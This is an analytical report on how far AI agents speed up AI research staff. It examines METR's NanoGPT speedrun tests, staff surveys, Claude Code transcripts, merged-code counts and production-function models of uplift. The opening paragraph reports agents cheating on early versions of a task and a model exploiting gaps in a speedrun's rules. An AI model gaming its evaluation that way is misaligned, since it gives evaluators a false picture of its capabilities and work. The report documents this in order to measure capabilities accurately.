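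Agents also tried to cheat on early versions of the task. METR then kept the timer and the final accuracy check in files that the agent couldn't edit. It also had the agent's program return its raw predictions so that METR's code could calculate the accuracy. Researchers have seen cheating on similar tasks. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* describes a test in which Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 tried to speed up the training of a small image classifier. Fable 5 excelled at the task but also at exploiting gaps in its rules.

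Newer models have improved at speedruns. In a November evaluation, METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, mainly because it performed strongly on a constrained version of the NanoGPT speedrun. (Anthropic had the chance to review and edit that summary.) The horizons of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 therefore probably understate what the best agents can now do alone. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

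### The missing curve for people with AI

The expenditure horizon compares people working without AI to AI working alone, but engineers at AI companies work with agents. Their progress would be a third curve on the graph. METR drew a hypothetical version of this curve but had no data for it.

The other two curves give only a rough idea of where it would be. The simplest way to combine a person and an agent is to let the agent work alone until further progress would cost less with people, and then have people take over. In the example above, a company would spend $500 on the agent and save a net $1,500. A total improvement of 10%, which would cost $25,000 with people alone, would then cost $23,500, an uplift of only 1.06x.

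People can get much more than this from an agent by giving it better ideas. How much more depends on which part of the work AI speeds up. One NanoGPT contributor spent about 25 hours on a record, around 20 of them looking for an idea, mostly without success, and most of the rest tuning the one that worked. If AI had done everything after the idea instantly, he would still have needed 20 hours, an uplift of 1.25x. If it had also halved the time he spent looking for the idea, he would have needed 10 hours, an uplift of 2.5x.

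The agents in METR's test mostly did the kind of tuning that took this contributor the least time. But an agent could help a person search for ideas even if its own ideas are poor. Another record took three days and about 30 ideas, most of which failed. Someone with several agents might have tested them all in one night, but would have needed more chips.

An uplift trial could measure the third curve directly. Researchers would give experienced contributors the same starting code and randomly decide who could use an agent. Everyone would have the same budget for their time, AI use and computing. If people with agents achieved a 2% improvement for $3,000 and people without them needed $5,000, the uplift per dollar would be 1.67x.

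The November pilot provided some of this missing evidence, because it measured the progress of people working with each of two models. But it used a different task from the speedrun and counted hours instead of dollars. It also had no group working without AI. With one, it would have measured total uplift, at least for that one script.

### Why a 52x speedup of training code is not an uplift

Anthropic's test of speeding up training code has produced far larger speedups than the NanoGPT speedrun. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. Anthropic estimates that a skilled person would need four to eight hours to make the code four times as fast.

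These numbers measure how much the model sped up the code, whereas an uplift measures how much it speeds up people's work. If an engineer needed 40 hours to make the code 52 times as fast by hand, but only two hours with Mythos Preview, her uplift on this task would be 20x. Anthropic reports neither time. Dividing 52 by 4 doesn't give an uplift either, because producing code that runs 13 times as fast as someone else's doesn't mean working 13 times as fast.

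Anthropic also warns that the result depends on how much the starting code can be improved, and that it is not a speedup of real training. On the NanoGPT code, which people had been improving for almost two years, Opus 4.8 gained only 1.5%. A company's main training code is probably more like NanoGPT, since engineers have a strong incentive to remove obvious waste from a program that runs on thousands of chips. Small research scripts that nobody has optimised may be more like Anthropic's test.

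Even a high uplift on this kind of task would matter little if engineers rarely did it. If an engineer spends one hour of her 40-hour week speeding up code, and AI makes her 20 times faster at it, she saves 57 minutes, which is an uplift of 1.02x for the week. She could gain more if the faster code let her run more experiments on the same chips, but the test doesn't measure that.

Anthropic also describes a project in which people and agents both worked on the open problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share they closed of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. Claude agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of compute.

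At the $150 an hour that METR assumed for NanoGPT, two people's time for a 40-hour week would cost $12,000. If the two researchers had kept progressing at the same rate, they would have reached about 35% for $18,000, so the agents were well ahead. The agents also did much better here than on NanoGPT, perhaps because far fewer people had already looked for easy improvements on this problem. But their methods did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, and people had chosen the problem and decided how to score it. The project shows that agents can design useful experiments once they have a clear goal, but it doesn't show how much faster the two researchers would have been with Claude's help.

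### Choosing the next research step

Anthropic has also tested whether Claude can choose what to do next, which is part of research judgement. It looked at sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. It picked 129 moments when the researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction. It showed different models the work up to each of those points and asked them to suggest a next step. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether each suggestion was better than what the researcher had done.

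Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, beat the researcher 51% of the time. In April 2026, Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time. With 129 moments, each figure has a margin of error of about eight or nine percentage points. The two results differ by about 2.1 standard errors if treated as independent samples, so the improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

Anthropic deliberately chose moments when its researchers had made a poor choice, so this result does not show that Mythos Preview has better judgement than they do. On another 127 moments, when the researcher's next step had been strong, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. If these rates hold in general, more than two thirds of a researcher's steps would have to be poor for Mythos Preview to beat the researcher more than half the time.

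Nobody carried out the models' suggestions, so the judge had to predict their results. It also didn't measure how much time a better suggestion would have saved. Suppose researchers lose 10% of their time to detours, and Mythos Preview would prevent 64% of that loss. They would save 6.4% of their time, an uplift of 1.07x. They would save less if they also followed its advice when their own plan was better, and when they choose between the two, they can't know how the session will end.

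## What surveys, work logs and code counts add

None of the trials described so far measured how much current models help an AI company's research staff. Most of the evidence from inside these companies comes from staff surveys, records of work with coding agents, and counts of code. These are much cheaper than a trial, but they have no control group, so measuring uplift requires staff or a model to estimate how much staff would have done without AI. Counts of code and of agents' working hours include no such estimate, so they measure activity rather than uplift.

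### METR's survey of technical workers

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 129 academics and PhD students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 48 founders and managers. It asked about the value of their work in three ways:

- How long would it have taken you without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's?
- How many copies of you, without AI, would your team have to hire to replace you?
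- What fraction of the value would you have produced without AI?

The median answers implied a value uplift of 1.4x to 2x, depending on the question. When METR asked about speed, the median was 3x. METR had expected the speed figure to be higher than the value figure, because people use AI for quick tasks of little value, but was surprised that the gap wasn't larger.

METR asked three questions about value, partly to see whether people contradicted themselves. Someone who says that last month's work would have taken two months without AI should also say that she would have produced half as much value in one month without AI. The answers to these two questions differed noticeably, and METR couldn't explain why. It had also expected people to give a higher number for copies than for months, because the copies would have to spend time coordinating, but the answers did not clearly show this.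 Overall, the value measures were moderately correlated.

METR also gave each response penalty points for signs of carelessness, such as claiming more experience with AI agents than with AI tools in general, or saying that AI made work faster but less valuable. The most common problem was a working week whose parts added up to far more than 100%. METR removed the ten worst of 359 responses. Only about a third of the responses had no penalty points. Even so, moving the cutoff hardly changed most of the main results, though it did change the 3x median for speed.

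These checks can detect careless respondents but not an error that everyone shares. If all respondents reported double their true uplift, their answers would still agree with each other.

The respondents' estimates for the past give reason to suspect such an error. They put their value uplift in March 2025 at 1.3x, which is close to the speedup that developers in METR's first trial believed they were getting at about that time, when AI was actually slowing them down. The survey covered different people doing different work, so 1.3x could still be right for its respondents. Their median estimate for March 2026 was 2x, and they forecast 2.5x for March 2027. METR wants to survey the same people again, which would show whether their forecasts match what they later report.

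METR's employees reported the smallest value gains of any group METR examined. They may have given more accurate answers because they knew how badly the developers in the first trial had misjudged their speed. They may instead have overcorrected, or AI may help less with their work. METR leans weakly towards the first explanation.

METR then examined the seven people who claimed a gain of at least 10x on two or more of the value questions. Two had public work it could inspect, and METR was confident that both had overstated their gains, judging by what was visible. It was somewhat suspicious of another two because their descriptions did not match its impression of what agents could do. A fifth seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, but METR thought this was better described as more output than as more valuable output. The last two gave too little information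 to judge. METR therefore could not confirm any of the seven claims, but claims this extreme are the most likely to be wrong and are weaker evidence about the typical answer.

If AI doubles the value of people's work, they should be willing to give up a lot to keep it. The median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep their AI tools for a month. METR considers this weak evidence. It had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the salaries, and some respondents named amounts above their entire estimated pay. Most of the benefit of employees' extra work also goes to their employer. METR suggests improving the question by giving respondents some chance of actually losing AI access for a month.

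The sample was also far from random. METR found most participants through GitHub, academic directories, its own contacts and X. Only about 2% of the people it emailed took part, and those with strong views about AI may have been more likely to do so. Half regularly used Claude Code. METR found higher reported gains among people who used AI more, so a sample with too many enthusiasts would make the medians too high.

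It is hard to say how much to discount survey answers. Surveys have tended to show larger gains than experiments, but most experiments tested tools from 2024 or earlier, while most surveys came later, when the tools were better. METR knows of only one study that measured both perceived and actual gains for the same people and tasks, its own early-2025 trial.

### Anthropic's staff polls

Anthropic has asked its own staff similar questions, with less detail. When it assessed Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, it surveyed 16 employees. According to the system card, they estimated that the model raised their productivity by 30% to 700%, or 1.3x to 8x. With only 16 answers, even the median is very uncertain, because its 95% confidence interval would run from the fourth-lowest answer to the fourth-highest.

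Anthropic used the same survey to decide whether the model might soon replace an entry-level researcher, and so whether it needed stricter safeguards. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* describes several problems with how Anthropic did this. The lowest probability staff could choose was "<50% chance", so someone who thought the chance was 1% had to give the same answer as someone who thought it was 45%. One heading referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see", which may have encouraged staff to say that the model lacked them.

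Five of the 16 initially chose a higher probability. Anthropic asked those five to clarify their answers, but did not contact those who had given the answer that implied less risk. It then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. One of the five had never directly answered the question. In the summary of its original review, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic for counting this as a no. METR saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations, though it had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone. It agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but based this on other evidence.

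Most of these problems would make a model look less capable than it is. But when people estimate their own productivity, they seem more likely to overstate how much a model helps them than to understate it. The same staff could therefore understate what a model can do and overstate how much it helps them in a single survey.

In the better-known poll, from March 2026, 130 of Anthropic's research staff gave a median of about 4x for Claude Mythos Preview. Chance matters much less with a sample this large. With the answers in order, the confidence interval for the median would run from about the 54th answer to the 77th. But a larger sample does not help if people misunderstand the question, and Anthropic concedes that many of them may not have thought carefully about its subtleties or their own biases. METR describes the poll as one held on Slack, the workplace chat app, which suggests that people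 answered quickly.

METR considers its own respondents' median of 2x for March 2026 consistent with the Opus 4.6 survey. Mythos Preview was a stronger model, so some of the rise to 4x may be real. But Anthropic also polled more people and may have asked them a different question.

Greenblatt complained in his Redwood Research post that Anthropic had published neither the question nor how long people spent answering it. It was also unclear whether the company believed the answer. These gaps mattered more than usual because Anthropic had not released Mythos Preview to the public, so outsiders could not test it themselves. The poll was almost the only direct public evidence of how much the model sped up its developers.

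Greenblatt estimated, with low confidence, that researcher uplift was 1.55x. He also thought that Anthropic employees who had considered the question in reasonable detail believed the figure was closer to 1.5x than to 4x, but he had no survey of them. His estimate is useful because he states exactly which quantity he means. The poll has actual data, but nobody outside Anthropic can precisely define the quantity it measured.

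Greenblatt's 1.55x estimate may also be too low. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that he expected a speedup of only 1.15x to 1.3x this year. That forecast seems to be about AI progress rather than researchers' productivity, so it doesn't contradict the 1.55x. But METR later estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about 1.9 times as fast as before. If Greenblatt underestimated how much progress would speed up, he may also have underestimated how much AI raises researchers' productivity.

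To get better estimates, Greenblatt would survey employees who understand the different meanings of uplift and are interested in forecasting AI, even if they are not a representative sample. He would prefer a third party to run the same survey at every company. METR recommends asking managers, or people who study productivity, instead of asking workers about themselves. Managers can at least compare what several people deliver. But experts have opinions about what the answer ought to be, and as with METR's own staff, it would be hard to tell whether their lower estimates were better informed or just more sceptical.

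For METR's October assessment, a small team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's employee surveys, staffing data and other internal records, and interviewed about 15 employees, according to Lorica. Because of Anthropic's redactions, outsiders still can't check how staff answers have changed since the 4x poll. METR saw the redacted evidence, but found that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

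### Estimating time saved from transcripts

Coding agents record every session, so a company can use those records instead of a survey to estimate how much time its staff saved. METR tried this on 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven of its technical staff produced in January 2026. For each person and day, it divided the time the work would have taken without AI by the time the person actually spent.

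To measure the time spent, METR divided the day into ten-minute windows and counted those in which the person had typed at least one message. Each window counted once, even if the person was using several agents. To estimate the time without AI, METR had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, summarise each transcript while keeping the code changes. GPT-5 then estimated how long an experienced engineer who knew the project would have needed for the parts that succeeded. METR told GPT-5 to ignore failed or abandoned work, the time needed to set up agents, and trivial bugs that the agent had introduced and then fixed.

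Time savings ranged from 1.5x to 13x, depending on the person. METR's researcher treats each figure as a "soft upper bound" on how much AI raised that person's productivity.

First, GPT-5's estimates were probably too long. METR compared them with 34 estimates by its staff, and GPT-5's were usually within a factor of two or three of the staff's, but most were higher. The staff also tend to do tasks they specialise in, which they would finish faster than a typical experienced engineer would. And GPT-5 assessed each transcript separately, so if a user gave up on a session and started again, it could count the same work twice.

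METR also asked several staff members to estimate how much faster Claude Code had made their work on particular days. All of their estimates were lower than the ones from the transcripts, and most fell below the 90% confidence interval. People tend to overestimate how much AI speeds them up, so if these staff members did too, the transcript estimates were too high by even more than this gap suggests.

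METR's count of the time people spent may also be too low. Suppose a researcher types a message at 10:02, reads the agent's output for half an hour and replies at 10:33. METR would count two ten-minute windows, or 20 minutes, although she spent 31 minutes on the task. The count can also be too high. If she types one short message and then does something else, METR would still count ten minutes.

Another problem is that some of the work was not worth much. One staff member judged that 3.5 of eight sets of code changes would not have existed without AI, and these made up about 47% of the time that all eight were estimated to take without AI. Anthropic's staff said in an earlier internal survey that 27% of their Claude-assisted work would not have happened otherwise.

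Finally, the transcripts leave out the rest of the job. METR gives the example of a researcher who spends four hours coding with Claude Code at a 4x time saving and four hours in meetings. Her day's work would have taken 20 hours without AI, so her overall uplift is 2.5x. But if she used to split her day evenly between coding and meetings, that figure is too high, because the work she used to do in eight hours would take five with AI, an uplift of 1.6x.

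The bound is soft because AI might help more with work outside Claude Code, such as asking a chatbot questions. METR thinks this is unlikely for these seven people.

The person with the highest time saving also ran the most agents at once, averaging at least 2.3 main agents on active days, compared with 1.05 to 1.52 for the others. This suggests that METR's trials, in which developers worked on one task at a time, may have missed some of the benefit of AI. But with only one such person, it is impossible to separate the effect of running many agents from that of the person's skill or choice of tasks. Someone who can start another agent without losing time may also give it less important work.

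The 13x figure and the low survey answers from METR staff come from the same organisation, within a few months of each other. They are compatible because the 13x figure covers only AI-assisted tasks, while the survey answers were about the value of all the staff's work.

A company could calibrate the transcript method by applying it to people in a randomised trial. If the method estimated a 4x saving and the trial measured 2x, the company could halve its transcript estimates for similar staff and tasks. METR proposes this kind of comparison. Until somebody does it, transcripts are better for tracking changes within one team than for estimating the size of the uplift.

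AI companies already analyse such records, though they have mostly published success rates. At Anthropic, Claude succeeded on 76% of the most open-ended tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another copy of Claude judged whether it had needed correction. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that success rates on its researchers' tasks generally rose between January and July, but more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. These figures don't measure how much time people saved. Staff also choose which tasks to give the agents, so if they gradually try harder ones, the success rate could stay flat while the tools improve.

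### Counting code

Anthropic counted merged code, a measure that does not depend on people's opinions. In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer merged eight times as many lines of code per day as in 2024. Judging by the timing, AI very likely caused most of the increase. Output per engineer was flat from 2021 to 2024, began to rise in 2025 when Claude could run code itself, and rose faster in 2026 when it could work alone for longer. Anthropic says it does not reward people for the number of lines they write.

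The figure is still a poor measure of productivity, and Anthropic says it is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true gain. Kwa suggests that AI might use more than twice as many lines as a person for the same function, and that some of the extra code may be only 5% to 20% as valuable as ordinary code. Quality is less of a concern than it was. Many of Anthropic's staff thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 but about equal by mid-2026. However, people have to review all this code, and a count of merged lines doesn't subtract the time that takes. Anthropic says review has become a new bottleneck.

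The amount of code produced can easily grow faster than the useful work it accomplishes. Anthropic notes that GitHub, which hosts much of the world's software, recorded about one billion commits in 2025 and was on pace for roughly 14 billion in 2026. The world's programmers probably did not become 14 times as productive in that year.

Anthropic gave a much higher figure for the third quarter in an October 2026 securities filing, which put daily code contributed per engineer at over 45 times the 2024 level, as Infobae (2026) reported in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September*. If the two figures measured the same thing, code per engineer would have grown more than fivefold in one quarter, after taking over a year to grow eightfold.

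The 8x and 45x figures may be defined differently. The 8x covers lines merged by a "typical" engineer, while the 45x covers code "contributed" per engineer, which could include code outside the main codebase. "Typical" may also mean the median, and a few people with many agents could raise the average far above that. The baseline for the 8x isn't entirely clear either, because it is 2021 to 2025 in the opening of Anthropic's essay but 2024 in the detailed discussion.

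The share of code attributed to Claude gives another reason to doubt that these figures mostly reflect useful work. If Claude wrote 90% of the code in a quarter when total output was 45 times the 2024 level, the other 10% would be 4.5 times the 2024 total, although engineers now write far less by hand. For the rest to be no larger than the 2024 total, Claude would have to have written about 98%, which is possible because Anthropic only said "over 90%". But Anthropic says the part of its earlier merged-code figure that it doesn't attribute to Claude includes automatically generated files and code whose origin its system failed to record. If the same is true here, the count may include a lot of text that didn't come from engineering effort by humans or AI.

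A sudden rise in code is therefore good evidence that people at Anthropic are delegating much more work to agents, but not that engineers became five times more productive over one summer.

### How much of the work AI does

Anthropic has also tried to measure how much of its research and development Claude does, not only how much of its code Claude writes. In a September 2026 post proposing that AI companies publish such figures, it estimated that Claude led about 26% of this work in August, up from under 1% in February.

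The most detailed account of the method is in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site IT之家. Anthropic took about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 categories, 378 of them at the most detailed level. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task and how much AI was involved. A separate Claude model then rated the tasks on a scale proposed by Epoch AI, from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without human involvement. At AL4, AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction and people only supervise.

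Claude did none of the measured work with full autonomy, but over 90% of it was at least at the level of collaboration between people and AI.

Like the share of code that AI writes, these percentages can't be converted into an uplift. If Claude did 26% of people's old work and they spent no time on it, they would have 1.35 times as much time (1/0.74) for the rest. The real gain could be larger, because Claude also helps with most of the other work, or smaller, because people have to supervise Claude.

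The share of work that Claude led rose very quickly, from under 1% to 26%, but Claude's overall involvement may have grown steadily. A task counts as AI-led only after Claude passes a certain level of independence, so a modest improvement across many tasks could make many of them count at once.

The estimated share could be too high or too low. The records omit conversations and thinking that nobody writes down, and people probably still do most of that work themselves, so the true share may be lower. A Claude model may also overrate or underrate how independently other copies of Claude work. Anthropic could check this by having researchers rate a random sample of their own tasks, preferably without seeing Claude's ratings.

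### Agent workdays and experiments at OpenAI

OpenAI instead measured how long agents work. In mid-August 2026, its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, counting eight hours as a workday for both. Before June, its agents' total running time was less than its staff's total working time.

An hour of agent time could be worth more or less than an hour of a researcher's time. An agent might do a week's work in an hour, or spend all night on an approach that a person would have dropped. If an agent's hour were worth a tenth as much as a researcher's, 3.1 agent-workdays would add 31% to the organisation's labour, and if it were worth the same, they would more than quadruple it. The ratio also measures running time rather than output, so it would fall by half if OpenAI made its agents twice as fast and gave them the same work.

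OpenAI also published how much its researchers use agents, valued at the prices customers pay. The median researcher was using more than $600 a day, and the top tenth more than $7,000. Over 250 working days, $600 a day comes to $150,000 a year. OpenAI probably wouldn't provide this much if it thought the agents were nearly useless, especially since it could use the same chips for experiments. But the chips cost OpenAI less than its customers pay, and it might accept some waste for now to learn how to automate research.

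The number of experiments is closer to what matters for AI progress. In August, OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments per active experimenter than at any time since it began tracking this in January 2025. The number rose along with Codex use, but OpenAI points out that its available compute also grew a lot over this period, which may explain part of the increase. Agents might also lead researchers to run many small experiments instead of a few well-chosen ones.

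Other observations from OpenAI suggest that agents are removing real obstacles. Researchers now post less often in an internal channel where they ask other teams for help with broken infrastructure. As far as OpenAI knows, the questions did not move to another channel staffed by people. One team stopped holding office hours for troubleshooting and now spends the time improving its systems. These savings are small, but they are harder to dismiss than extra lines of code because people were already doing these tasks before AI was available.

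High-level planning was still a very small share of what the agents wrote. OpenAI expects the work that agents can't do to take up more of researchers' time and increasingly limit the pace of research.

The table compares the main figures. The answers about value in METR's survey come closest to measuring value uplift, but few of the respondents build frontier models. The figures from inside AI companies cover people who do, but they mostly measure something other than value uplift.

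| Source | Population | Date | Quantity measured | Figure | Likely direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR survey | 349 technical workers | February–April 2026 | Self-reported value uplift | 1.4x to 2x (medians) | Too high |
| METR survey | Same | Same | Self-reported speedup on tasks | 3x (median) | Too high, especially as a measure of value |
| Anthropic survey on Opus 4.6 | 16 staff | Early 2026 | Self-reported productivity gain | 1.3x to 8x (range) | Probably too high |
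| Anthropic poll on Mythos Preview | 130 research staff | March 2026 | Self-reported output compared with no AI | About 4x (median) | Probably too high |
| Greenblatt, Redwood Research | Anthropic staff | April 2026 | Researcher uplift (a personal guess) | About 1.55x | Unclear, possibly too low |
| METR transcripts | 7 technical staff | January 2026 | Time saved on tasks done with Claude Code | 1.5x to 13x (range) | Too high as a measure of overall uplift |
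| Anthropic merged code | Its engineers | Second quarter of 2026, compared with 2024 | Lines merged per engineer per day | 8x | Too high as a measure of productivity |
| Anthropic securities filing | Its engineers | Third quarter of 2026, compared with 2024 | Code contributed per engineer per day | Over 45x | Much too high as a measure of productivity |
| Anthropic, reported by IT之家 | Its AI research and development work | August 2026 | Share of work that Claude led | About 26% | Unclear, and not an uplift |
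| OpenAI | Its research organisation | Mid-August 2026 | Agent-workdays per human workday | 3.1 | Unclear, and not an uplift |

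## From more code to a more productive researcher

In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. But an engineer who writes eight times as much code still has to plan experiments, interpret results and go to meetings. How much more productive she becomes depends partly on how much of her job was coding, how well extra code can make up for a shortage of other work, and whether the new code is as useful as the old.

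### Amdahl's law

Take a researcher who codes for 20 hours of a 40-hour week. If AI makes her coding eight times as fast, her usual work takes 2.5 hours of coding and 20 hours of everything else, an uplift of 40/22.5, or 1.78x. Even if coding took no time at all, she would still need 20 hours, so her uplift could not exceed 2x. This limit is known as Amdahl's law. Let β be the share of her time that went to coding before AI, and let g be her coding uplift, the factor by which AI raises the amount of code she produces per hour of coding. Then:

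uplift = 1 / (β/g + 1 − β)

However large g becomes, the uplift stays below 1/(1 − β). Anthropic uses the law to explain its bottleneck in code review.

The law assumes that she needs the same mix of coding and other work as before, so it gives her old-task uplift. Her value uplift is at least as high if she can rearrange her week sensibly. Without AI, she might spend two days working out which of six data filters is most promising, then code that one. With AI, she can code all six in an afternoon and compare the results, if she has the chips to run them. She has replaced some of her thinking with code, so her value uplift can exceed 2x even though AI has not sped up her thinking.

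### Two production functions

Economists describe this kind of trade-off with a production function, a formula for how much output a given combination of inputs yields. Here the inputs are code and everything else a researcher does, and the output is the value of her research.

The simplest choice is the Cobb-Douglas function, in which doubling the amount of code always raises the value of research by the same percentage. If coding took half of her time before AI, each doubling adds 41%. Eight times as much code is three doublings, so her research becomes 1.41³, or about 2.83, times as valuable. Let C be the amount of code, N the amount of other work and Y the value of her research, each as a multiple of its level before AI. Then:

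Y = C^β × N^(1−β)

Cobb-Douglas fixes how easily code can replace other work. The constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function lets this vary, through a number called the elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is near zero, the two inputs are like left and right shoes, to use an example from Kwa, and more of one is useless without more of the other. When σ is large they are like butter and margarine, and either will do. The function is:

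Y = [β × C^ρ + (1 − β) × N^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

As σ approaches 1, this becomes Cobb-Douglas. If the researcher divides her time as well as she can both before and after AI arrives, her uplift U is:

U = [β × g^(σ−1) + 1 − β]^(1/(σ−1))

Setting σ to 0 gives Amdahl's law. A cap remains for any σ below 1, but it rises with σ. With β at 0.5, the cap is 2x when σ is 0 and 4x when σ is 0.5.

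Researchers' overall uplift depends on σ as well as on how much faster they code. A coding uplift of 8x gives an overall uplift of 2.2x if σ is 0.5, 2.8x if σ is 1 and 4.5x if σ is 2. Nobody has measured σ for AI research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), a theoretical model of AI research, assumes that σ is between 0 and 1, though its σ describes substitution between research tasks in general rather than between coding and everything else.

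### Kwa's estimate from the eightfold increase

In his July note, Kwa avoids much of this problem by starting from the code output factor, M, which is how many times more code people produce in total. M differs from the coding uplift because people may change how many hours they code. Someone who produces 16 times as much code per hour but codes for half as long has an M of 8. If people divide their time well, the quantities are related by:

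M = g^σ / U^(σ−1)

Kwa takes M = 8 and β = 0.5, and assumes that AI speeds up only coding. Under Cobb-Douglas, U is M^β, or 2.83x. For σ between 0.5 and 2, U stays between 2.75x and 2.91x.

The range is narrow because the increase in code limits the possible combinations of σ and coding uplift. If σ is 0.5, extra code is not much use without more of the other work, so researchers would move most of their time out of coding. To still produce eight times as much code, they would need a coding uplift of 23x. If σ is 2, they would spend most of their time coding, and a coding uplift of 4.8x would be enough. A large speedup on work that is hard to substitute happens to raise productivity about as much as a modest speedup on work that is easy to substitute.

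They are worth about the same because 8 is close to e², or 7.39. For σ near 1, Kwa shows that changing σ changes the logarithm of the uplift by approximately:

β(1 − β) × [−ln M + (ln M)²/2] × (σ − 1)

The first term in the square brackets is negative because a higher σ means that a smaller coding uplift could have produced the observed amount of code. The second is positive because a given coding uplift is worth more when code can replace other work. They cancel when M = e² ≈ 7.4. At M = 8, the terms are −2.08 and 2.16, so raising σ by 1 raises the estimated uplift by only about 2%.

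Kwa also argues that σ cannot be very low. If σ were zero, researchers could at most double their code output, because they would have no use for more. If it were 0.3, they would need a coding uplift of about 114x and would now spend only 3.5% of their time coding, which he finds implausible. He considers σ of at least 0.5 reasonable.

The estimate is much more sensitive to β, and Kwa says that a more thorough analysis should vary it. Under Cobb-Douglas, eight times as much code gives an uplift of 1.9x if coding took 30% of researchers' time before AI, and 4.3x if it took 70%. The uplift falls below 2x if coding took less than a third of their time.

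On the other hand, if AI also made everything else 1.3 times as fast, the Cobb-Douglas estimate would rise from 2.83x to 3.22x.

### Applying the formulas to a 45-fold increase

Anthropic's later figure, for the third quarter of 2026, is over 45 times as much code per engineer as in 2024, which is far above e². The results for M = 45 below come from putting 45 into Kwa's formulas, with β still at 0.5. They are not his own results, because he wrote his note before Anthropic published the figure.

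| σ | Uplift if M = 8 | Coding uplift required | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift if M = 45 | Coding uplift required | Share of time now spent coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.75x | 23x | 17% | 3.7x | 550x | 4% |
| 0.7 | 2.80x | 12.5x | 32% | 4.9x | 116x | 19% |
| 1 | 2.83x | 8x | 50% | 6.7x | 45x | 50% |
| 1.5 | 2.86x | 5.7x | 70% | 9.6x | 27x | 84% |
| 2 | 2.91x | 4.8x | 83% | 12.2x | 23x | 96% |

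The estimate now ranges from 3.7x to 12.2x, so σ is now too important to ignore. Near σ = 1, the uplift is about 40 times as sensitive to σ as it was at M = 8.

The two ends of this range are hard to believe. At the low end, engineers would have to code 550 times as fast as before. At the high end, they would have to do almost nothing but code, yet Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, reports that the median Anthropic employee spends 20% more time in meetings than a year ago. (That figure covers all employees, not only engineers.)

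Even the middle of the range requires a very large coding uplift. Someone who used to code half the time can at most double her coding hours, so whatever σ is, she would need to produce at least 22.5 times as much code per hour. The largest time saving METR estimated from its staff's transcripts in January was 13x, and that was a soft upper bound. Newer models may save more time, but it seems more likely that much of the code in the 45-fold increase is not equivalent to the old code.

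Different definitions may also account for some of the jump. The filing's figure is the average daily volume of code contributed to Anthropic's codebase per engineer, according to Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026). Kwa's 8x is merged code per active contributor, meaning anyone who wrote some of the code in the previous twelve months. If staff who aren't engineers now produce a lot of code with Claude, and the filing's figure is all code divided by the number of engineers, that alone would make the newer figure higher.

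The number of commits has grown more slowly. *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of an Anthropic report on its own workforce, gives a 5.1-fold rise in commits per engineer since December 2025, when code per person was about 2.5 times its earlier level. If useful code has since grown in line with commits, M would be about 13 (2.5 × 5.1), and the uplift would be 3.1x to 4.1x for σ between 0.5 and 2. This is only a rough check, because commits vary in size and the calculation combines two different measures.

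### Longer code and less useful code

All these estimates assume that a line of new code is worth as much as a line of old code, but AI may write more lines to do the same thing. Kwa looked at ten developers in METR's early-2025 trial who had completed tasks both with and without AI. They added 1.22 to 2.57 times as many lines (95% confidence interval) when they could use AI.

Under Cobb-Douglas with β at 0.5, the estimated uplift falls from 2.83x to 2x if code is twice as long for the same function. Kwa's central estimate is that it is 1.83 times as long, a figure he calls sketchy. On that estimate, Anthropic would have 4.4 times as much equivalent code and an uplift of 2.1x.

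Kwa replies that extra length probably inflates the count by no more than about two times. Code per person was 2.5 times its old level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. AI already wrote most of the code at the start of this period, and Kwa has heard that the newer models are not much wordier, so longer code probably explains little of the later growth. This argument is reasonable for the growth since late 2025, but longer code could still explain some of the earlier rise to 2.5 times. In January 2026, Anthropic's *Understand Claude Code’s impact with contribution metrics* reported only a 67% increase in pull requests merged per engineer per day. If the baselines are similar, the average pull request had become about 1.5 times as long.

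Kwa also concedes that a very high coding uplift could make code longer, because people would no longer have time to read it. This worry is greater for the 45x count. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce.

Some of the extra code may also come from Cadillac tasks, which people do only because AI has made them quick. One of Kwa's examples from METR is a web interface for viewing long agent runs.

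Kwa replies that the CES function already includes part of this effect, because each extra piece of code is worth less than the one before. A further discount makes sense only if people produce more barely useful code than the function implies. That could easily happen, since the function has only one number for how quickly extra code loses value, and that number wasn't based on dashboards.

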